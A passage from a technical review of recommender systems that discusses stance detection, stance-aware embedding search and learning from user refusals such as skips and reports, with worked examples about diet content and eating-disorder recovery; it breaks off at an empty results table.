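The models could do this because each dataset has few targets and people tend to use different words to discuss each one. A tweet that mentions the unborn is about abortion and probably against it, so a model can guess the stance without being given the target. A good score on such data doesn't show that the model can tell "against dieting" from "against recovery".

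Garg and Caragea's remedy changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word's representation draws on the others. They added a constant to the attention scores among the words of the target, which produced small but consistent gains of 1.1 points for BERT and 1.8 for BERTweet.

Some texts in VAST are harder to label because they favour one topic and oppose another. Allaway and McKeown's own model labelled 55 percent of these correctly, compared with 73 percent of the rest. Recovery posts are often like this, since they support eating and oppose dieting.

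VAST's overall scores also overstate how well the models tell "for" from "against". The BERT-based model scored 0.661 on unseen topics, averaged over three labels, but only 0.546 on "for" and 0.584 on "against". Its score on "neutral" must therefore have been about 0.85. Most of the neutral examples pair a comment with an unrelated topic, such as a comment about online health advice with the topic of home schooling, so the model could get that score by detecting the mismatch. The two lower scores are the relevant ones for a recommender that has already found the topic.

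### Quoting a slogan in order to reject it

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who posts "summer bodies are made in winter" as advice uses the slogan, while someone who quotes it to explain what was wrong with their old gym only mentions it. Counterspeech, which answers harmful speech, often has to quote it. A filter that can't tell use from mention will remove the rebuttal along with the slogan, and a preference model with the same flaw will record the rebuttal's author as liking the slogan.

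Training data can cause this confusion. Mohammad and colleagues told annotators to label a tweet as favourable if it merely echoed somebody else's favourable stance and the writer's own stance was unclear. This is reasonable for retweets, which people often share because they agree. But it teaches a model to treat a bare quotation as endorsement, which would be wrong when a person in recovery posts a list of things people used to tell them.

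Allaway and McKeown tested texts with quotations separately because writers may disagree with the passages they quote. Their model was right on 66.1 percent of texts with quotations and 66.3 percent of texts without, so quotations alone had little visible effect on accuracy. Sarcasm lowered accuracy by about three points. But writers often quote passages they agree with, so these averages could hide a serious weakness on rebuttals. A team that cares about counterspeech should build a test set in which every text quotes a position and then rejects it.

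### What large language models have changed

Many recent systems give a large language model the text and the target and ask for the label. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes language models as a dominant approach and lists several refinements. Some systems have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, some divide the work among cooperating agents, and some add background about the target from Wikipedia. Another approach uses a language model to write synthetic examples to train a different model.

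*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) cites work from 2024 in reporting that language models have surpassed specialised stance models. Language models also need no labelled examples for each new target, which suits a platform where subjects people want to avoid are too varied to list in advance.

Language models still have trouble recognising when a text takes no position. *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a shared task in which teams compete on the same data, gives scores for several baseline models. In one of its two tracks, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 0.7475 averaged over "for" and "against", and 0.6101 when the average included "none". These figures imply a score of about 0.34 for "none" alone (3 × 0.6101 − 2 × 0.7475).

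Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable, so results should be better today. But the weak label matters for preference models, because a system that finds a position in a neutral remark about lunch will record someone as for or against something when they expressed neither view.

Language models still depend on tone, as earlier systems did. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) describes two known biases. A model's labels can follow the sentiment of the text, or the model's own bias for or against the target. One team trained a second network to correct the labels afterwards. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* describes another risk, that a model associates certain views with certain demographic groups. On a video platform, a model could guess that a young woman who writes about food is in favour of dieting.

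Giving the model more context can help or hurt. *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) treats stance detection in conversations as a separate task, because a reply such as "exactly, never again" means little without the message above it. But according to *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025), the stance of outside information biases a language model's labels, so someone could change them by editing Wikipedia. A thread full of diet tips might similarly bias the label of a dissenting reply towards "for". A simple check is to label a sample of replies with and without the thread, then have a person read the ones whose labels change.

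### Searching by stance

A language model that reads each text together with each target is accurate but slow. A platform with a million posts and 200 targets would need 200 million readings. With embeddings, it needs to read each post and each target only once, and comparing the embeddings takes little computation. This is why retrieval systems encode the two separately.

Encoding the text and topic separately makes stance harder to detect, though. When Allaway and McKeown did this with BERT, the model scored 0.454 on unseen topics, compared with 0.661 when it read the two together.

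Negation is the simplest case of the problem. Suppose a person types "no weight-loss videos" and the system compares texts by counting shared words. The request has three words and shares two of them with an item labelled "weight-loss videos", so their cosine similarity is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. Naming the unwanted subject raises its score, while "gardening videos" scores only 0.41.

*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) reviews tests in which modern embeddings, though more sophisticated than word counts, often behave like them and treat an instruction as extra keywords. For plain exclusions, it is safer to extract the unwanted subject and subtract points from whatever matches it than to put "no" in a search query.

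One way to represent stance is to give it its own embedding. In *TATA*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) trained one embedding to group passages by topic and another to group them by stance, whatever their topic. A classifier that combined the two scored 0.771 on VAST's unseen topics, compared with 0.723 for earlier work. Their system still takes each passage and its topic together as input, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for search. But recommenders could benefit from the separation by using one embedding for a subject's salience and the other for its direction.

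### A test of stance in search results

Sparacino and colleagues measured how well embeddings handle stance in search. Each query combines an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", with a claim. The model turns the query and every document into embeddings and returns the documents with the highest cosine similarity to the query. Each document is one of four types. The table illustrates them with invented answers to a request for arguments against crash diets.

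| Type | Topic | Stance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Right | Right | "Crash diets fail because the weight comes back." |
| Hard negative | Right | Wrong | "Crash diets work because quick results keep people going." |
| Semi-hard negative | Wrong | Right | "Betting adverts do harm because they reach people in debt." |
| Easy negative | Wrong | Wrong | "School gardens are worth it because children eat what they grow." |

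The main score is Precision@R. If a claim has four correct documents, R is 4 and the score is the share of the top four results that are correct. The stance error is the share of those four results that are hard negatives.

The researchers tested the embedding models Qwen3-Embedding-8B (the largest), Instructor-XL and BGE-Large. On 71 claims held out from the training data, the untuned Qwen model had a Precision@R of 0.597 and a stance error of 39.7 percent. Nearly all of its results were on the right topic, but only 60 percent of those took the requested side. Ignoring the instruction would have given about 50 percent, since the claims had about as many supporting arguments as attacking ones. The other two models were barely above that, at 54 and 52 percent.

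They then tuned the models by contrastive learning. Each training example has a query, a document the model should return and a hard negative, and training moves the query closer to the right document and away from the wrong one. The loss is −log[e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σe^(s⁻))], where s⁺ is the query's scaled similarity to the right document, s⁻ is its scaled similarity to a wrong one, and the sum covers the wrong documents in the batch. The loss is close to zero when the query is much more similar to the right document than to any wrong one.

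Tuning cut Qwen's stance error on the held-out claims from 39.7 to 2.0 percent and raised its Precision@R to 0.950. The other two models' stance errors fell below 10 percent. An embedding can therefore represent stance quite well, and the untuned models failed mainly because nothing in their training had made them represent it.

Posts on a real platform would probably be harder to tell apart. The example arguments in Sparacino and colleagues' paper open with "The claim is true because" or "The claim is false because", so a tuned model could learn to match "rejecting" with the word "false". People who write about their recovery give no such signal. These openings also make the untuned results look worse, because those models often returned the wrong side even when a document's first few words stated its position.

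### Topical collapse

After tuning, the models more often retrieved arguments with the right stance but the wrong topic. On a validation set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share of such results rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent for Qwen and from 7.5 to about 23 percent for Instructor-XL. On a small set of arguments about brain tumour treatments, the rise was large enough to lower Qwen's Precision@R slightly, from 0.666 to 0.639. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse", meaning that the model has become so sensitive to the requested stance that it gives too little weight to the topic.

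To find out why, they removed one word of the query at a time. For a query Q, a document D and a word w, the effect of the removal is

Δ(w) = sim(Q without w, D) − sim(Q, D).

They calculated three measures from these effects:

- Relative instruction sensitivity is the sum of |Δ(w)| over the words of the instruction, divided by the sum of |Δ(w)| over all the words of the query.
- Relative claim sensitivity is the same ratio for the words of the claim, so the two add up to about 1.
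- Directional impact is the average of Δ(w), with its sign, over the stance words alone, such as "rejecting". It should be positive for a hard negative, because removing "rejecting" removes the reason to exclude that document.

Suppose the query is the instruction "Find statements rejecting" followed by the claim "crash diets work", and the document defends crash diets. Removing "rejecting" raises the similarity by 0.04, and removing "find" or "statements" changes it by 0.01 each. Removing "crash", "diets" or "work" changes it by 0.08, 0.12 or 0.04 respectively. The changes total 0.30, of which 0.06 comes from the instruction, so the instruction sensitivity is 0.2 and the claim sensitivity is 0.8. The directional impact is +0.04, the increase from removing "rejecting".

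The untuned Qwen model behaved similarly, with a claim sensitivity of 0.75 on the held-out data and a directional impact of about 0.04 for hard negatives. After tuning, the directional impact rose to 0.24 for hard negatives and fell from about −0.01 to −0.20 for correct documents, so the stance word now had the intended effect on both. Claim sensitivity fell to 0.64.

The rise in results on the wrong topic is better evidence of collapse than the fall in claim sensitivity. Claim sensitivity is a share, so it drops whenever the instruction gains influence, even if the claim words matter just as much as before. Removing a word can also disturb the query's grammar, as the researchers acknowledge.

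### Repairing the training data

Sparacino and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to ignore the topic because every wrong document in the training examples was on the right topic. So they built a mixed curriculum in which a third of the wrong documents were hard negatives, a third semi-hard and a third easy, keeping the total at 31,800 examples.

They also worried that supporting and attacking arguments differ in vocabulary and structure, which would give the model a shortcut. In another version, they replaced half of the hard negatives with copies that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google language model, rewrote to keep the facts but reverse the conclusion. For example, one original argues that Atlantis was not real because archaeologists have found no ruins or tools. Its copy accepts that there are no ruins or tools but argues that their absence doesn't disprove Atlantis. Simply inserting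 "not" could have produced false statements, and a model might have learned to spot those instead of the stance.

The copies shared far more wording with their originals than ordinary pairs of opposing arguments shared with each other. The average overlap, measured as shared words divided by all the distinct words in the pair, was 0.59 for the copies and 0.09 for the ordinary pairs.

The table gives the results on a separate evaluation set of 750 claims.

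| Model | Training | Stance error | Right stance, wrong topic | Precision@R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | None | 33.5% | 2.3% | 0.628 |
| | Hard negatives only | 3.9% | 11.7% | 0.824 |
| | Mixed | 4.9% | 9.8% | 0.835 |
| | Mixed, with inverted copies | 6.2% | 7.8% | 0.845 |
| Instructor-XL | None | 41.1% | 2.7% | 0.543 |
| | Hard negatives only | 17.5% | 10.1% | 0.702 |
| | Mixed | 28.2% | 5.1% | 0.651 |
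| | Mixed, with inverted copies | 31.4% | 4.1% | 0.630 |
| BGE-Large | None | 35.9% | 9.0% | 0.497 |
| | Hard negatives only | 12.4% | 20.7% | 0.627 |
| | Mixed | 17.3% | 12.5% | 0.677 |
| | Mixed, with inverted copies | 23.2% | 8.5% | 0.657 |

In all three models, the repairs reduced topical collapse but stance errors rose. Qwen lost little and ended with the best precision, while the two smaller models lost much of what tuning had gained. The researchers attribute the smaller models' losses to limited capacity. Another possible cause is that the mixed curriculum has only a third as many hard negatives, and smaller models may need more. Adding the other documents without removing any hard negatives could separate the two explanations.

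The version with the best precision may not be the best for a person in recovery, because Precision@R counts a post about gardening and a post promoting crash diets as equally bad answers to a request for arguments against crash diets. Compared with training Qwen on hard negatives alone, the full repair adds 2.3 points of stance error and removes 4.3 points of results on the wrong topic, counting easy negatives too. If a stance error does more than about 1.9 times the harm of an irrelevant post (4.3 ÷ 2.3), the version trained on hard negatives alone is better.

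Other parts of a search system can undo the gains. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each candidate and reorders the list. When Sparacino and colleagues put a standard one, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, after the tuned Qwen model, the stance error on the held-out claims rose from 2.0 back up to 35.3 percent and Precision@R fell from 0.950 to 0.645. Reading the texts together didn't help because nobody had trained the reranker to take stance into account.

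Keyword search has a milder version of this effect. Giving it a 10 percent weight in the final score improved Qwen's precision on the tumour arguments from 0.690 to 0.723, since rare medical terms need exact matches. But that set has only 14 claims. On the 750-claim evaluation set, the same change raised the stance error from 6.2 to 8.3 percent with no gain in precision.

### One recovery post, read three ways

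An invented post reads: "'Summer bodies are made in winter,' my coach used to say. I believed it for six years. This week I deleted my calorie app and had cake with my sister, and it was wonderful."

| Method | What it extracts | What a recommender might conclude about the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Topic matching | Bodies, coach, calorie app: dieting and fitness | Interested in dieting |
| Topic plus sentiment | Dieting, positive tone ("wonderful") | Enjoys dieting, so send more |
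| Stance towards "calorie counting" | Against | Probably wants less of it |
| Stance towards "recovery from an eating disorder" | For, though the post never mentions recovery | Probably wants more support |

Topic matching doesn't detect whether a writer is for or against something, and sentiment analysis can get it backwards. It can mistake someone who wants something for someone avoiding it just as easily as the reverse. For example, "I feel awful whenever I skip my calorie log, so I'm never deleting this app" favours calorie counting but has a negative tone, so a sentiment system would record its writer as an avoider.

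The stance method gets the post right only if it treats the coach's slogan as a quotation, infers opposition from the deletion of an app, and gives two targets in the same text different labels. Allaway and McKeown's model did poorly on texts that support one topic and oppose another. When a text expressed a stance on a topic without naming it, the model labelled 62 percent correctly, compared with 71 percent of the rest.

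Now suppose the platform is deciding whether to show this post to someone else. A reader who wants encouragement may welcome it, but another may want a feed with no calorie apps, even deleted ones, though the stance label is the same for both. The girl in the case report, for example, was triggered even by videos opposing anorexia.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mostly on how many texts the system must handle and whether it knows the targets in advance.

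| Situation | Suggested method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A person's own posts, reviews or messages | A current language model that reads the text and target together, with "no stance" and "unclear" as allowed answers | Whether it invents positions in neutral texts |
| Millions of posts, a short list of sensitive targets | Label each post once per target and store the labels, using a smaller classifier if cost requires it | Whether the label changes when the target does |
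| Free-text searches for one side of an issue | A large embedding model tuned on hard negatives, with any reranker tuned too | Stance errors and wrong topics, as separate figures |
| "Show me nothing about this" | Topic matching used as a filter | Whether it also removes support that the person wants |

If a person has already said whether they want to see a subject or avoid it, topic matching is enough. Stance detection is worth using when a platform wants to remove content that promotes a subject but keep content that criticizes it or supports people affected by it.

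Public benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on sensitive subjects. Zhang and colleagues list about twenty datasets with predefined targets, mostly politicians, public policy, Covid-19 and companies. None is devoted to dieting, drinking or gambling, so a team should label some of its own posts. If a model detects 90 percent of 400 posts that oppose the target, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, precise enough to choose between two models.

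The team also needs to know how common each stance is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts about calorie counting oppose it, and a classifier finds 90 of them but also mislabels 10 percent of the other 900. It will mark 180 posts as opposing calorie counting, but half of them won't. A platform that fills a recovery feed from those 180 posts would show users many posts of the kind they asked to avoid, even though the classifier is right 90 percent of the time. Sending posts to the feed only when the classifier is very confident would reduce this problem, but it would also miss more posts that do oppose calorie counting.

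Even a perfect classifier would leave much of the original problem unsolved. What people write is good evidence of what they want, but the stance of what they watch is much weaker evidence, because someone trying to avoid something may finish videos both for and against it. Classifying whole people rather than single texts can also oversimplify their views. Zhang and colleagues note that most studies of users' stances sort people into supporters and opponents, assuming everyone has a clear position. Someone drawn to dieting content who also wants to be free of it fits neither group.

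Most people also write very little. In the study of X's feed, replies were only a small part of the recorded engagement, and the record left out every post that people read without responding. If someone watches diet videos without commenting, a stance model has no text of theirs to label.

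## Learning from refusals: skips, dislikes and reports as training data

People who never write about a subject can still refuse it by pressing "Not interested", blocking an account or swiping a video away. A preference model can learn from these refusals that someone wants to avoid something, which watch time alone doesn't show. But deliberate refusals are rare, and a single press seldom shows what the person objected to.

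### What a refusal can mean

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of personalised feeds, mainly on Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote). Many swiped past videos quickly or clicked on posts because they expected the platform to treat these actions as feedback. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback, to distinguish it from the same actions done without that intention.

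The table lists some of the behaviours, the direction and scope the researchers assigned to each, and the number of participants who mentioned it. The last column gives reasons for caution, several of them from the interviews.

| Behaviour | Type | Direction | Scope | People | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" | Explicit | Less | One post | 21 | The objection may be to the subject, the quality, an advert or mere repetition |
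| Report a post or user | Explicit | Less | One post or user | 3 | The post may break the rules, whatever its subject |
| Block a user | Explicit | Less | One user | 2 | One account may cover many subjects |
| Turn off personalisation | Explicit | Less | Whole feed | 3 | The reason may be privacy or fear of addiction |
| Swipe past or ignore a post | Intentional implicit | Less | One post | 20 | A hurried swipe looks the same |
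| Start a new search | Intentional implicit | More | Whole feed | 19 | The person may be trying to drown out something else |
| Click a post | Intentional implicit | More | One post | 14 | A click out of curiosity looks the same |
| Stop using or switch platforms | Intentional implicit | Less | Whole feed | 12 | It doesn't identify a subject |

A log doesn't record why someone swiped, so a swipe meant to tell the system something produces the same entry as one made because the user's bus arrived. Even pressing "Not interested" doesn't always mean dislike. One participant pressed it on posts that were too alike, hoping for more variety. Another liked fashion but not every style of it.

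People also have reasons not to press the "Not interested" button. Several found swiping quicker, and one worried that if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it. A model that treated her not pressing it as acceptance would be wrong.

How much a refusal covers matters as much as the fact that it is negative. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes a woman who loved food videos and was shown one of people barbecuing rabbits. She found it cruel and said it made her feel physically uncomfortable. It would have been a mistake to remove all food videos from her feed or to show her another video of rabbits being barbecued.

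One remedy is to ask people what they are refusing. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, present a system at Meta in which a language model reads the post and writes several possible reasons, such as a subtopic or a style, for the person to choose from. The system stores the answer in a profile that the person can edit. A language model then gives each candidate post an alignment score, which is positive if the post matches a stated interest and negative if it matches a stated dislike. The system removes posts below a threshold and ranks the rest by

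final score = α × alignment + (1 − α) × predicted engagement.

With α = 0.5, a crash-diet video with an alignment of −0.8 and a predicted engagement of 0.9 would score 0.05, if it passed the threshold at all. A gardening video with an alignment of 0.6 and a predicted engagement of 0.3 would score 0.45.

When Xu and colleagues' system updates a user's profile, a language model adds related interests and deletes contradictory records. If it extended "no dieting" to "no food", a person in recovery could lose the posts that help them. Deleting contradictory records could also erase evidence that someone's wants are mixed.

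### How rarely people refuse

De Toni and colleagues found that only about 29 percent of Kuaishou users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" on any video during one month in 2022. Among the 7,601 users they analysed from this group, 60 percent refused fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and only 4 percent refused 1 in 100 or more. Including the 71 percent who refused nothing, nearly nine in ten users refused fewer than 1 video in 1,000.

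The median user in the smaller group watched 4,623 videos that month. At a refusal rate below 1 in 1,000, a model would have at most four refusals from that user to learn from. Chen, Chen and colleagues report that explicit negative feedback is similarly rare at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where it makes up about 0.3 percent of interactions.

Kuaishou's buttons take several taps to reach, which probably discourages people from using them. It also complicates the finding that people watch reported and unreported videos for equally long, because some of the recorded watch time may be time spent looking for the button. Videos most commonly last between 7 and 12 seconds, so someone who spends five seconds looking for it may appear to have watched half the video.

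A few videos were shown twice. When people reported a video only on its second showing, their average watch time rose from 0.5 seconds on the first showing to 10.7 on the second. It rose almost as high, from 2.7 seconds to 10.5, for videos that people never reported, so the longer second viewing doesn't seem specific to refusals, although De Toni and colleagues suggest that people may review unwanted videos more thoroughly before reporting them. The half-second first viewing is more informative because it suggests that a very quick skip can be an early sign of a refusal.

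Even a clear refusal did not always have an effect. About 8 percent of the users in this group were shown a video they had already reported.

### What silence is worth

In the earlier constructed example, only refusals could distinguish an avoider from an enthusiast, and the starting odds were 9 to 1 in favour of an enthusiast. Equal starting odds make it easier to see how much the refusals contribute.

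Suppose avoiders and enthusiasts are equally common, and that avoiders refuse 1 percent of diet videos while enthusiasts refuse 0.05 percent. The probability of refusing none of 100 videos is 0.99^100, or 0.37, for an avoider and 0.9995^100, or 0.95, for an enthusiast. If a person refuses none, the probability that they are an avoider is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.95), or 28 percent. If they refuse at least one, it is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.05), or about 93 percent.

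The second row of the table uses rates ten times lower, which are closer to the behaviour of most Kuaishou users.

| Avoiders refuse | Enthusiasts refuse | Chance of an avoider after at least one refusal in 100 | Chance of an avoider after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 93% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 95% | 48% |

A refusal is just as informative at the lower rates, but the platform learns almost nothing from the absence of one. It will usually get no refusal from an avoider, since only about one in ten would refuse anything in 100 videos.

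Waiting for more data helps only if everyone presses the button sometimes. At the higher rates, 1,000 videos without a refusal would cut the chance that the viewer is an avoider to less than 0.01 percent. But if half of each group never presses the button, the correct figure is 38 percent. A model that assumes everyone uses the button would become almost certain that a silent avoider welcomes diet videos. A safer model estimates how readily each person uses the button and treats silence from someone who has never pressed it as missing evidence.

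### Teaching a model what not to recommend

The most direct way to use refusals is to treat them as negative labels. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, for a Google short-form content platform with billions of users. Their model handles retrieval, selecting hundreds of candidates from a huge catalogue.

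The original model learned only from items with positive feedback. The loss for each was −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to recommending the item, so the loss falls as p rises. For items with negative feedback, the researchers added a "not-to-recommend" loss, −log(1 − p). An unwanted item adds 0.69 to the loss when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.01, so training lowers p for these items.

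The slope of the new loss is 1/(1 − p), which stays close to 1 when p is small. A more obvious method would be to keep the original loss and give disliked items a negative weight, but the slope of log p is 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. In a huge catalogue nearly every p is close to zero, so that method could produce enormous training updates.

Wang and colleagues tested how the model responds to a dislike by simulating users who had each consumed 49 recommended items. At the 50th, they compared two versions of the same user. Both spent a long time on the item, but one also disliked it. This comparison is close to the paired-account test proposed earlier for detecting a sign error.

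The original model made the same recommendations whether or not a user had disliked an item. When the researchers added dislikes to the user's history but not to the training labels, the share of recommendations from the disliked item's content cluster fell by 22.7 percent. When they added dislikes to both, that share fell by 60.8 percent, and the share from the item's creator fell by 64.1 percent. The model can detect a dislike from the history, but it learns from the labels to recommend less of what the person disliked.

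This is the clearest evidence that a preference model can respond to whether a user wants something or wants to avoid it, even when attention stays the same. But the simulation measured only the next set of candidates, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. About 40 percent of the similar recommendations also remained after an unmistakable refusal.

### Why skips help with a different problem

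Skips are far more common than dislikes. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), also at Tencent, report in *Beyond Positive Signals* that only 7.4 percent of the behaviour in one public Kuaishou dataset is positive. Most models that read a person's history in order include only the items that person clicked, bought or finished. Cheng and colleagues replaced some of these with recently skipped items. A history of 100 items might contain the latest 50 positive items and the latest 50 skipped ones, merged in chronological order.

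Each item also needs a marker, because a skipped diet video and a finished one otherwise have the same embedding. The simplest marker is a list of numbers that the model learns and adds to every skipped item, with another list for positive items. But skipping a diet video matters more when the candidate is another diet video than when it is about gardening. The researchers' full method therefore adjusts each past item's embedding h according to the candidate:

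h′ = h + s(2g − 1)e.

Here s is +1 for a positive item and −1 for a skipped one, e represents how the past item relates to the candidate, and g is a learned value between 0 and 1. When g is close to 1, the model moves a finished item towards the candidate and a skipped item away from it. When g is 0.5, it leaves both where they were. (In practice g is a list of numbers, so the model can do this separately for each entry of the embedding.)

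Adding skips improved predictions in all five model designs that Cheng and colleagues tested on three public datasets. They measured the improvement by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random positive item above a random negative one. AUC rose by 1.9 to 9.6 percent in relative terms, and most of the gain came from the simple marker.

Training on skips may do little for someone who is trying to avoid a subject. In the constructed example, the avoider and the enthusiast skip diet videos equally often, so recording skips doesn't help tell them apart. AUC doesn't reveal the problem, because it measures only how well the model predicts engagement. Skips are more useful for finding subjects that a person doesn't care about.

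Half-hearted viewing is limited as a signal in a similar way. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) study "tolerance", in which people begin something out of curiosity and continue for a while after realising they don't want it. In their surveys, 90 percent of respondents agreed that clicking on a product without taking further action suggests a lack of real interest, and 88 percent agreed about watching much less of a video than usual. Labelling such behaviour as weak evidence of disinterest corrects many false positives, but someone who watches to the end because they want to avoid the subject shows neither sign.

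### Signed graphs

Another approach represents people and items as a graph. An ordinary graph links each person to the items they engaged with, and the recommender gives linked people and items similar embeddings (lists of numbers). A signed graph adds negative links for refusals. SiReN, a well-known signed model, learns one embedding from the positive links and another from the negative ones, so a single embedding doesn't have to represent both liking and refusal.

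Signed graph models, which represent negative feedback separately from positive feedback, should suit people who engage strongly with a subject they refuse. But when De Toni and colleagues used four graph models to score Kuaishou videos for a filter, the two signed models did no better than the two unsigned ones. The filter had to replace more videos with the signed models' scores to achieve the same reduction in unwanted content.

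De Toni and colleagues think that Kuaishou has too few refusals to make the negative embeddings reliable. This is plausible given the button figures, but they did not test it by adding refusals. Their result comes from one dataset and one use of the scores, so signed graphs may still help where people refuse things more often.

### A separate model of dislikes

In *CONREC*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba built a model solely to predict what people will refuse, using data from Taobao, the company's shopping site. They argue that reversing a model of what people like would not work, because people are indifferent to most items they don't engage with. Blocking whole categories is too crude, because a customer who refuses bulky shoes may still want other shoes.

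One difference between predicting refusals and predicting purchases is that a person's next refusal is a poor guide to what they dislike most. It fell in their main category of dislikes only 7 percent of the time, because the platform had already stopped showing much of what they had refused before. Their next refusal therefore depends heavily on what the platform shows them. Looking at every refusal over the next seven days raised the figure to 18 percent, and adding items that the same people tend to refuse raised it to 25 percent.

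The second difference was that an existing language-model recommender got worse at predicting refusals when the researchers gave it each person's positive history as well as their refusals. Its hit rate, which is how often a person's next refusal appears among 20 predicted items, fell by about 45 percent. Positive histories are usually at least five times as long as refusal histories, so the refusals had too little influence on its predictions.

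CoNRec starts with a language model and gives each product a short code derived from its title and picture. Its developers first trained it to pick out the item a person had refused from a set that also contained three items the person had bought. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good predictions. They gave the model three days of refusals first, then the full history of refusals, and positive behaviour only at the end. The reward was the prediction's similarity to the closest future refusal, minus a penalty for its similarity to the closest item the person later responded to positively.

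CoNRec picked the refused item out of 20 candidates 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent for the best earlier method and 5 percent for guessing. When it had to generate items from the whole catalogue, its 20 predictions included something the person refused in the next seven days only 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for the best earlier method. The first test is closer to the intended use, which is to list likely dislikes in advance and remove recommendations that resemble them too closely. Chen, Wu and colleagues leave deployment to future work.

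The penalty for positive behaviour could bring back the sign error. Positive behaviour on Taobao includes clicks, so if someone refuses one weight-loss product and then clicks on another, the penalty trains the model not to predict that they dislike weight-loss products. For most shoppers this is a sensible correction. On a platform where people keep clicking on things they want to avoid, leaving clicks out of the penalty and keeping only deliberate acts such as purchases would be safer.

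### "Negatives" that nobody refused

Some researchers train language models to recommend items through preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected items. In a simple version, the loss for one pair is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − γ), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the model's scores for the preferred and rejected items, σ is the logistic function, and γ is the margin by which r⁺ should exceed r⁻. If r⁺ is 1 higher than r⁻, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so a larger margin pushes the two scores further apart.

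Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, use a larger margin for examples where a second, simpler recommender rates the rejected item as more likely to be truly unwanted. They also share rejected items among people with similar histories, which gives the model more comparisons with little extra computation. Their method improved recommendation performance by 13 percent on public data about books, music and games.

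Ding and colleagues sample these "negatives" at random from items that the person has no record of interacting with, so they are not refusals. Diet videos watched by someone trying to avoid them would count as preferred, while gardening videos that person had never seen could count as rejected. Researchers often use "negative" in this sense, so anyone judging a system should ask where its negatives come from.

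A team could instead use real refusals as the rejected examples, but it should then reconsider sharing them between users with similar viewing histories. An avoider and an enthusiast have similar histories, so the method might apply the avoider's refusals to the enthusiast.

### Filtering with a guarantee

Refusals can also set the strictness of a filter, without retraining the recommender. De Toni and colleagues do this with conformal risk control, a statistical method for keeping an average error below a chosen limit. It works as follows:

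1. Give every candidate video a score, such as its predicted relevance or the predicted chance that the person will not refuse it.
2. Discard videos that score below a threshold λ, and show up to k of the rest in the ranker's usual order.
3. Define the risk as the share of the displayed videos that the person refuses.
4. Take n users whose refusals the platform has logged but did not use in training, and calculate their average risk, R(λ), at each threshold.
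5. Choose the smallest threshold for which n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable risk.

The expected risk for a new user is then at most α, however good or bad the recommender is. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for a new user who refuses everything. Suppose a platform has 999 users for step 4 and wants a risk of at most 1 percent. If thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give average risks of 1.6, 1.1 and 0.85 percent, it must choose 0.4, since 0.999 × 0.85 + 0.1 is about 0.95 percent. With fewer than 99 users, no threshold could guarantee 1 percent, because 1/(n + 1) alone would exceed it.

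The guarantee requires that the new user come from the same population as the others and that the risk not rise as the threshold does. Removing videos can increase the risk if it is measured as the share of remaining videos that are unwanted, although De Toni and colleagues argue that it cannot. If one video in ten is unwanted and the filter removes the other nine, the share rises from 10 to 100 percent. They mention a standard fix, which is to treat the risk at each threshold as the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one.

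A strict filter may leave too few videos to fill the feed. De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos the person has already seen and did not report. They tested this on Kuaishou data from 5,657 users, with lists of 20 videos, and the share of unwanted videos stayed at or below each target.

The protection lowered ranking quality. Removing videos without replacing them sharply reduced nDCG, a measure that gives most credit for putting relevant items near the top. Replacing them reduced it less, but both methods lost relevant videos that the person had not seen before. Reducing the risk to zero required removing or replacing everything in the list.

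The guarantee also failed when any previously seen video could serve as a replacement, since people sometimes report a video only on its second showing. Restricting replacements to videos the person had watched for a minimum time restored the guarantee. Raising that minimum made the replacements safer but left fewer of them.

This restriction is a serious weakness for an avoider. The "safe" videos are those the person watched and did not report, which include most of the diet videos in an avoider's history. De Toni and colleagues also ranked the replacements by original watch time, so the most gripping would come first. The filter could replace a new diet video with an old one. De Toni and colleagues suggest liked videos, watch-later lists or community-curated lists as alternatives, and any of these would be better for someone in recovery.

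The guarantee is also an average across users. If 99 people refuse nothing and one person refuses every video in their list, the average risk is 1 percent and the platform has met its target. In the Kuaishou test, people who refused more had a disproportionate influence on the threshold, which made the filter stricter than necessary for everyone else. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each person who has provided enough data, but few people refuse often enough for that.

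### Results on live platforms

Several companies have tested these methods by giving some users the new version and comparing them with users who kept the old one.

| Test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
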